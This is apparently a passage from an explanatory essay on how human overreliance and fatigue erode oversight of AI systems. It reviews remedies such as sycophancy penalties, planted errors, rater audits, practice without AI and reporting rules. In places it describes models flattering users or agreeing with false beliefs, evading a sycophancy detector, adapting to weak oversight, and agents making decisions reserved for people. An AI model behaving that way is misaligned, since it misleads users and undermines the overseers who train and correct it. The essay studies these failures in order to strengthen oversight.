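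People's relationships with AI could also divide them. Some may grow attached to AI companions and defend them, while others may resist systems that seem to restrict their freedom. Jedlička imagines "AI-loyalists", including workers whose jobs depend on the industry, in open conflict with people displaced by AI.

The outcome could also vary by country. Early decisions can fix a technology's path for generations, as Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 did for the width of railway tracks. The European Union, China and the United States already regulate AI differently, so Jedlička considers a uniform, worldwide loss of influence unlikely.

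These arguments lead to what Jedlička calls a social singularity, an abrupt change in society that people bring about because they expect transformative AI. This change could come before the technology does, and could slow, redirect or stop its development. If many people believed a prediction of disempowerment, their response might then keep it from coming true.

Jedlička makes a good case that a smooth, unopposed decline is only one possibility, but doesn't make a good case that the alternatives are safer. Early decisions could also lock in a bad outcome, and a failed revolt could strengthen whoever put it down. Jedlička concedes that machine-breaking often had only a brief direct effect, that current protests are too small to stop AI's spread, and that a gradual decline could continue long before people revolt.

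There seems to be no direct reply to this objection, but Kulveit and colleagues answered part of it in advance. They expect AI surveillance and policing to make protest less effective, and economic incentives to shape the politics and culture that might otherwise resist. By their argument, past resistance may also be a poor guide to the future, because strikes work when employers need the strikers, and AI would remove that leverage.

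The disagreement therefore depends largely on when people resist. They can resist most effectively while institutions still need them, but their worst losses may come later. They could act in time if they respond to the losses they expect, as Jedlička thinks they might, but they may have little leverage left if they wait until the harm is obvious.

The online essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes a different objection, that even if wages disappeared, some people would still own capital, governments could tax the income from AI, and human audiences would decide which culture succeeds. It concludes that the convincing versions of the scenario either need misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power. It also argues that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, with AI's help, and that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good.

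Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this too. Taxes would protect people only as long as the state chose to use them that way, and culture shapes what audiences want. The difference between the two outcomes might also matter little to most people. An AI system that faithfully served a few owners would be aligned with them but could be badly misaligned with the public.

### Forces that push back

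People trust AI less after they see it make mistakes, but the experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that this happens only once they learn the right answers. Someone who follows bad pension advice from an AI may not discover the mistake for thirty years. By then, millions of others may have followed the same advice, so comparing results with them would reveal nothing unusual.

Competition helps when a rival can show that a model has a fault and customers can switch. It helps much less if the rival's model has the same fault or if customers like the fault, as some people like flattery. It can even make matters worse if customers cannot tell checked work from unchecked work, because the company that skips the checks can charge less.

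Legal liability gives companies a reason to check if victims can trace the harm. Suppose a $10 check prevents a 1% chance of $5,000 in damage, or $50 of damage on average. A company that had to pay for all the damage would do the check. But if victims traced only one case in ten back to the company, skipping the check would cost it $5 on average, which is less than the price of the check. Checking saves the company money only if victims trace more than one case in five.

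Harm is harder to trace to its source when many AI agents interact. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes harms that nobody can attribute to a single agent, and others that fall on people who had no part in the activity. Audits can help because they look for faults before anyone has to trace the damage. But Catalini and colleagues describe an automated investment fund that earns steady returns while building up a hidden risk, and an auditor may see nothing wrong with it until it collapses.

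Accurate AI can also improve people's judgement, as it did in experiments by Glickman and Sharot and by Conlon and Schwardmann. Good models could therefore correct widespread human mistakes as efficiently as bad ones spread them. They are least likely to improve judgement in the cases where they make rare errors, since people have little practice at spotting those errors and many users will make the same mistake at once.

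### What the evidence supports

The evidence is strongest that a model's own behaviour can become misaligned, as GPT-4o's did.

There is also evidence, mostly from short experiments, that products can affect users in ways they would not choose, such as making them more confident in wrong answers. Clear signs of serious harm are rare in ordinary use, but even a rare effect can affect many people when hundreds of millions use the same product.

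The evidence does not yet show that AI is making institutions drift from what the public wants. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much popular culture it produces. These would measure how far AI had replaced people, but a government office could automate most of its work and serve the public better than before. A more direct test would compare similar public agencies that automated at different times, to see whether the early ones became slower to correct mistakes after citizens complained or less likely to change policies most people opposed.

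## What could interrupt the loop?

A measure can stop runaway growth without eliminating any link in the loop. The loop gain is the product of the links' strengths, so halving the strength of one link halves the gain. With a gain of 1.5, a disturbance keeps growing, but if the gain is halved to 0.75, the disturbance levels off at four times its original size. Researchers have proposed measures for every link, but most of the evidence for them comes from short experiments, simulations or argument alone. Nobody appears to have tested whether any of these measures weakens the whole loop.

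### Changing what training rewards

Shapira and colleagues derive a correction for training that would make a model agree with users' false beliefs more often. The developer subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of every answer that endorses the false belief. The penalty is

λ = max{0, (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀)}.

As before, β is the training pressure. m₁ is the average of exp(βr) over the original model's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the average over its correcting answers. The penalty is zero if training would not increase agreement even without it.

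In the earlier example, the original model agreed 30% of the time and agreement earned 1 more unit of reward than correction. At β = 1 the penalty is also 1, so agreement stays at 30% instead of rising to 54%. If one correction in a hundred is clear enough to earn 3 units, the penalty falls to 0.83 at β = 1 and 0.19 at β = 2. At β = 3 there is no penalty, because training reduces agreement without one.

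This correction gives the model closest to what ordinary RLHF would produce, among all models that agree with false beliefs no more often than the original. Closeness is measured by KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions. Every agreeing answer loses the same amount of reward, so training still favours the better answers among those that agree and among those that don't.

Agreement is hard to detect. Users often imply an opinion without stating it, and an answer can endorse one by what it leaves out. A model under strong training pressure might learn to agree in ways the detector misses. The developer also has to know that the user is wrong, or the penalty will discourage agreement with users who are right. Shapira and colleagues cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when the reward was used to choose among several answers.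 Shapira and colleagues have not measured whether their own version preserves more of RLHF's benefits than a cruder one. Even a perfect penalty would leave agreement at the original 30% and would not address a security hole in code.

Another option is to collect ratings after people know how an answer turned out. In their paper on overreliance, Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging reliance by its outcomes, which for advice or plans may take days or weeks to appear. Cursor's simplified reward gives an idea of how much this could help. A wrong suggestion with a false approval rate of 40% earned +0.15 on average. Suppose the developer later discovers a share d of the accepted errors and counts them as rejections. The average reward becomes

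0.4(1 − d) − 0.25,

which is negative once d exceeds 37.5%. If the false approval rate is 95%, as it was for Anthropic's testers late in a session, the developer has to discover about 74% of the accepted errors before training discourages them.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a faster version in *RLHS*. Raters saw a simulation of the consequences of a model's advice before they rated it. In tasks such as shopping and restaurant recommendations, models trained on these ratings served users better than models trained with ordinary RLHF. But the simulation won't help raters notice a problem it leaves out, such as a security hole.

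Waiting for real consequences has different drawbacks. By the time someone discovers a security hole, the developer may have replaced the model. Some users also never recognise the harm, like the Claude users who adopted false beliefs and still tended to approve of the conversations.

Developers can also test the raters by mixing in comparisons whose right answers experts have already established and measuring how often the raters choose correctly. A common alternative is to check whether raters agree with one another, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that this does not remove errors the raters share. For example, five tired raters might agree perfectly because they all prefer the same fluent but wrong answer.

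Suppose a developer audits its raters using comparisons with known right answers, and they choose correctly on 80% of 500 in the morning and 65% of another 500 in the evening. Chance would almost never produce so large a gap, so the developer could give the evening ratings less weight. The same gap for one person with 20 comparisons in each session could easily be luck, so these audits are better at finding conditions that make ratings less accurate than at identifying inaccurate raters. They also need experts' time and cannot be used where no answer is clearly right, as in many conversations about relationships.

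Mitchell and colleagues consider such audits essential. They think training on preferences can be part of oversight only if somebody compares the approval signals with independent measures of how well people are checking. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a different audit, which would search finished models' replies for signs that the raters were strained, such as immediate and intense validation. Outsiders could run it without data on the raters' hours or workloads, which developers seldom release. The audit is still only a plan, and causes other than strain could produce the same style.

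### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

People may check an AI's answer better if they commit to their own first. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this so that the AI's answer doesn't become the starting point for the person's judgement. An auditor can also compare the person's initial answer with the final decision.

The best-known test is *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), an experiment with 199 people. Some participants had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to click to see it, and some had to wait for it. Taken together, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing a suggestion and an explanation. They helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't.

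Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. If a company that relies on user approval ran an A/B test like the one OpenAI used for GPT-4o, users would probably prefer the version that let them approve without thinking, and the company might release that one.

Much overreliance also remains when people commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. Glickman and Sharot's participants and the students studied by Jones and colleagues all did this, and many still changed their answers when the AI disagreed. Neither experiment included people who had not committed first, so committing may still have reduced overreliance substantially.

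On a long task, deciding first would mean doing the work twice. A programmer could instead take two minutes to list what a change must include before reading the agent's version. For the web form, the list might include "reject unsafe input". Such a list could help especially with omissions, since a missing check leaves nothing on the screen to notice. It would do little for a programmer who doesn't know the form needs the check.

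Mitchell and colleagues also suggest asking for fewer approvals. An agent could finish a logical unit of work and present it for one review, while automatic checks handle whatever needs no judgement. The user could then give each remaining decision more attention. But one careless approval would let through a whole batch of changes, so the batches have to be small enough to read.

### Planting known errors

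A company can measure its false approval rate by planting errors in the work people review and counting how many they miss. Anthropic did this when it slipped dangerous commands into its testers' requests. According to Pistillo and colleagues, US regulators already require similar tests in other fields. The Transportation Security Administration projects images of fake weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray feeds. Clinical laboratories must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside real patients' samples, or face sanctions. These precedents show that the method is practical in safety-critical work, but they don't show how much it improves detection.

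Planted errors also help estimate how many real errors people miss. Suppose reviewers catch 70 of 100 planted errors and find 35 real ones. If real errors are just as hard to catch, there were about 50 of them, and reviewers missed 15. But if the planted errors were too easy and reviewers catch only 30% of real ones, there were about 117, and reviewers missed 82. A company could make the test more realistic by replanting real errors that were discovered after someone had approved them, although this leaves out the kinds that nobody has discovered.

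Telling reviewers what they missed may also improve their checking, as it seemed to in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment with hidden defects. Planting errors would also make errors more common, which should counter the prevalence effect. If one change in fifty is faulty, planting one more in every fifty doubles the rate. However, reviewers would probably raise more false alarms.

Besides taking up reviewers' time, these tests require somebody to remove every planted error that a reviewer approves, or real faults will end up in the product. Pistillo and colleagues warn that people behave differently when they suspect a test, so the results probably overstate how many errors reviewers ordinarily catch. Scores for individuals are also unreliable, since someone who catches 7 of 10 planted errors could have a true catch rate anywhere between about 40% and 89%.

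Mitchell and colleagues describe several ways to monitor reviewers without planting errors. A company could track whether reviewers spend less time on each review, disagree with the agent less often, or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. These signs are harder to interpret than a missed error. A reviewer may approve more quickly because the agent has improved.

They also warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance. An employer could collect data to improve oversight and then use it in performance reviews. Once a measure becomes a target, reviewers have a reason to improve their numbers without improving their checking. They can leave a change open during lunch to increase their recorded reading time, or reject harmless changes to increase their disagreement count. Results on planted errors are harder to fake, but reviewers may learn to recognise those errors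 and look for nothing else. Reporting results only for whole teams would protect individuals and avoid the least reliable scores, but the company would not know who needed help.

One proposal, which covers the whole loop, is for a company to track whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its users show signs of fatigue. If it did, the agent might be adapting to weak oversight or encouraging it. Simpler tasks could also explain the change, since users may save them for the end of the day, so the company would have to compare similar tasks first.

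### Breaks, rotation and separate reviewers

The remedies Mitchell and colleagues suggest for fatigue are simpler: enforced breaks, shifts for long tasks, and having people alternate between doing the same work with and without AI. They cite no trial of these measures with AI agents. In Anthropic's test, even testers early in a session let through about 83% of the dangerous commands, which suggests a limit to how much rest can help.

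Agents' users normally approve work that they want finished, which gives them a reason not to look for faults. A separate reviewer could help with this. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the person who checks the work should not benefit from its approval, and that employers should remove output targets that punish careful checking. They base this partly on earlier work, according to which oversight is effective only if the overseer wants to do the job well, gains from doing it well and is competent to do it.

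The main drawback is the extra labour, because a second person has to learn what the work was for before they can judge it. A company whose output is already growing faster than its capacity to review it, like the one He and colleagues studied, could use separate reviewers only for changes that are hard to undo, such as those affecting payments or passwords. It would then rely on someone to classify the changes correctly.

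### Regular practice without AI

None of these measures rebuilds a lost skill. Park and colleagues simulated a rule that people must do a fixed share of their tasks without AI. With AI capability at 0.9, the rule had these effects on average final skill, which started at about 0.8:

| Share of tasks done without AI | Final skill |
|---|---|
| No rule | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.22 |
| 20% | 0.31 |
| 30% | 0.42 |
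| 40% | 0.53 |

Park and colleagues emphasise that the 20% rule preserves 92% more skill than no rule. But the 20% rule still leaves people with less than 40% of their initial skill, and below the 0.5 that the paper treats as the threshold for resilience. Only the 40% rule keeps skill above that threshold.

The paper's basic equations suggest why 20% achieves so little. When skill is near zero, learning outpaces forgetting only if the learning speed α times the share of tasks practised exceeds the forgetting speed β times the share delegated. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.03, people who delegate as much as they are allowed must practise on more than 37.5% of tasks, or their skill eventually falls close to zero. The simulated averages are higher partly because some people delegate little and stay skilled. The exact percentages depend on these settings, which nobody has measured for programmers or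 any other profession.

Random AI failures have a similar effect in the simulation, because they force people to work unaided. Final skill was 0.13 with a perfectly reliable AI and 0.35 when the AI was unavailable a quarter of the time. Planned practice gives the same benefit more safely, since people can choose a quiet day. Park and colleagues cite a US Federal Aviation Administration recommendation that pilots fly by hand more often when their workload is low, but they report no measurement of whether this preserves skill.

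One estimate is that an AI-free day reduces that day's productivity by about 20%, or 4% of the productivity of a five-day week. The loss grows as the AI becomes more useful. If an agent doubles a programmer's output, a day without it means losing half a day's work, or 10% of the week's. A company also gets only part of the benefit of AI-free days, because programmers take their skills with them when they leave.

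Some experimental evidence supports keeping people involved in the work. The Turkish students whose AI tutor gave hints instead of answers did not fall behind. For oversight, people should probably practice finding faults as well as writing code.

### Changing when people delegate

Huang and Vishnoi use their model of skill and delegation to examine three ways of discouraging heavy reliance. In one, people cut back on AI faster than usual whenever their own work turns out better than the AI's. This has no effect while the AI is ahead, so it would not have helped the person in the earlier example, who started with a skill of 0.4 and never overtook an AI at 0.5. It helps people who are already better than the AI and might otherwise come to rely on it.

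A second method makes delegation less attractive, for example by adding an extra step in the software or giving credit for work done unaided. With a penalty of 0.11 on every delegated task, the AI's average error of 0.25 counts as 0.36, the same as the person's own error at the start. The person in the example would then keep learning instead of losing their skill. With an AI at 0.9, whose average error is 0.01, the same protection requires a penalty of 0.35. As the AI improves, people must therefore sacrifice more quality in their work to keep their skill.

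In the third method, a teacher marks AI-generated work more harshly when they detect it, giving it an error of 1 − θₐ instead of (1 − θₐ)². With an AI at 0.5, the teacher has to detect 44% of the delegated work to raise the AI's apparent error from 0.25 to 0.36. With an AI at 0.9, even perfect detection raises the apparent error only from 0.01 to 0.10, which is too little to save this person's skill. The method also makes no sense in a job where the employer wants people to use AI.

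Biswas tried three remedies for social proof in the simulation with a weak AI and hard tasks.

| Condition | Answers people verify | Overreliance score | Loss compared with the best choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 4% | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Colleagues' checking is visible | 100% | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Unchecked use has less social influence | 17% | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Checking takes a quarter of the effort | 12% | not given | 0.24 |

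In Biswas's simulation, visible checking completely reversed the cascade because people copied colleagues who checked, just as they had copied those who didn't. However, Biswas set the influence of visible checking at more than three times that of unchecked use. Seeing every colleague check increased the appeal of checking by as much as the difference in value between a fully correct answer and a wrong one. When the influence was weaker, the recovery was only partial.

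Biswas concludes that changing what people see others do works better than making checking easier. But the comparison depends on the strength chosen for each remedy, and in a separate analysis in the same paper, the effort of checking was the most influential setting under these conditions. In a real office, visible checking would probably take the form of a label on each piece of work, and people could add the label without checking anything. Random audits of labelled work would make this harder. An experiment with real teams could cheaply test whether visible checking helps by showing the labels to some teams and not others, then comparing how many planted errors each team caught.

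Models could also help people decide when to check their answers. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models to express uncertainty and changing reward functions that favour unwarranted confidence. This would help users catch errors in answers the model is unsure about, but they could miss more of the other errors if they take a confident tone to mean they don't need to check.

### Laws, reports and outside assessors

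Companies may not adopt measures that cost money and annoy users unless somebody requires them to. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, the people overseeing a system must be able to notice anomalies, interpret its output, stay alert to overreliance, and override or reverse what it does. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring.

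The duty would not normally cover an ordinary coding agent. Mitchell and colleagues also object that such rules barely address whether a person can realistically meet the requirements at every decision. An overseer who has the power to stop a system but approves 95% of its dangerous actions might satisfy a regulator who looks only at job descriptions and software controls. A stronger rule would require companies to measure the false approval rate.

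Pistillo and colleagues propose something close to this for AI companies. They want a US government centre for AI standards, known as CAISSI, to set rules for reporting how much research, review and decision-making companies have handed to AI agents. Companies would plant flaws throughout their agents' work and report the share that got past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. They would also report how long people took to review and fix what the monitors flagged. The government could treat a sudden increase as a warning that reviewers were overwhelmed.

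Each company would list the decisions it reserves for people, such as approving a large training run or weakening the oversight of agents. It would test whether the people responsible reject deliberately flawed proposals, and disclose any case in which an agent made a reserved decision itself. It would also report how much computing power agents can use for experiments without permission. Anthropic is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions but has not said which ones.

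Companies would have to break these figures down by task and flag any line of research that agents lead from start to finish, because an average can hide one. If agents lead every task in one project out of ten and none in the others, a company could truthfully report that agents lead about 10% of its research, even though one project runs without human direction.

This is a proposal, and no company has published the central measurement. Reporting a fault also doesn't fix it, because a regulator has to understand the figures and be able to act on them. A company could plant flaws that are easy to find unless someone else designs the test. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want independent assessors to examine the reports. Their own organisation, Apollo Research, does this kind of work, so they have an interest in the outcome.

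Outside assessors began working inside Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic (October 2026) announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI (November 2026) announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. These organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

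Six people cannot read a meaningful share of the 50 million or more transcripts that Anthropic's agents produce in a week. They could do more by testing the company's monitoring, for example by planting faults and tracing what happens to them. Access doesn't guarantee that the public will learn what they find. METR's assessment of Anthropic was heavily redacted, and Pistillo and colleagues report that a planned check of how much computing power went to safety was dropped partway through. Both arrangements are voluntary, so a company could end them when the findings become inconvenient.

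### When the overseer's judgement has already declined

Many of these measures assume that the overseer is still competent. Deciding before seeing the AI's answer doesn't help someone who can no longer work out an answer. Mitchell and colleagues also propose prompts such as "what evidence would change your mind?", which help only people who could recognise that evidence. Making checks visible may lead a whole team to check, but they may all still miss the same fault.

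Mitchell and colleagues argue that breaks, rotation, separate reviewers, planted errors and audits remain effective because they do not depend on the overseer's judgement at the time. This is persuasive when the overseer is tired, because a timer can enforce a break whether or not they feel tired, and a missed planted error reveals a lapse they did not notice. But breaks and rotation do little for an overseer who has lost the skill, and a separate reviewer helps only if the reviewer still has it.

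Planted errors can help tell these two cases apart. Reviewers who catch more of them after a week off were probably tired, while those who don't improve after a rest and a bonus probably need training. Either way, the company learns that these reviewers' approvals are unreliable and can stop using them to train its AI, which breaks the last link in the loop even before anyone's checking improves.

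If the whole profession has lost the skill, nobody can do a good job of designing realistic errors or judging what the reviewers missed. One precaution would be to keep a small group of auditors in regular practice without AI. If 5% of a company's programmers worked unaided one day a week, this would take up 1% of its programming days. It is not known whether one day a week is enough, and Park and colleagues' simulation suggests that it may not be.

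Automatic tests work the same way every time, even if everyone's judgement declines. But they cover only the properties that someone thought to specify, so writing good ones still takes skill.

| Measure | Link it weakens | Support so far | Main cost or limit | If the overseer's judgement has declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement penalty | Approval to training | Proof; experiment on a similar penalty | Needs a reliable detector | Still works |
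| Ratings after consequences | Approval to training | Experiment with simulated outcomes | Delay; hidden harms | Works for harms that surface |
| Audits of raters | Approval to training | Proposal | Expert time | Works if the experts keep their skill |
| Deciding first | Reliance to weak checking | Experiment | Time; users dislike it | Little help |
| Planted errors | Reliance to weak checking | Small experiment; use in other fields | Surveillance; gaming | Reveals the decline |
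| Breaks and rotation | Reliance to weak checking | Proposal | More staff | Helps with fatigue, not lost skill |
| Separate reviewers | Reliance to weak checking | Proposal | More staff | Works if they keep their skill |
| Practice without AI | Reliance to lost skill | Simulation | Lost output | May rebuild skill slowly |
| Added cost of delegating | Persuasion to reliance | Mathematical model | Worse work at first | Little help once skill is low |
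| Visible checking | Reliance to weak checking | Simulation | People can fake it | More checking, not better checking |
| EU oversight duty | Reliance to weak checking | Law | Doesn't measure detection | Little help |
| Handoff reporting | Weak checking to the next model | Proposal | Needs a regulator that acts | Reveals the decline |
| Embedded assessors | Weak checking to the next model | In use since late 2026 | Redactions; limited scope | Works if they stay independent and skilled |
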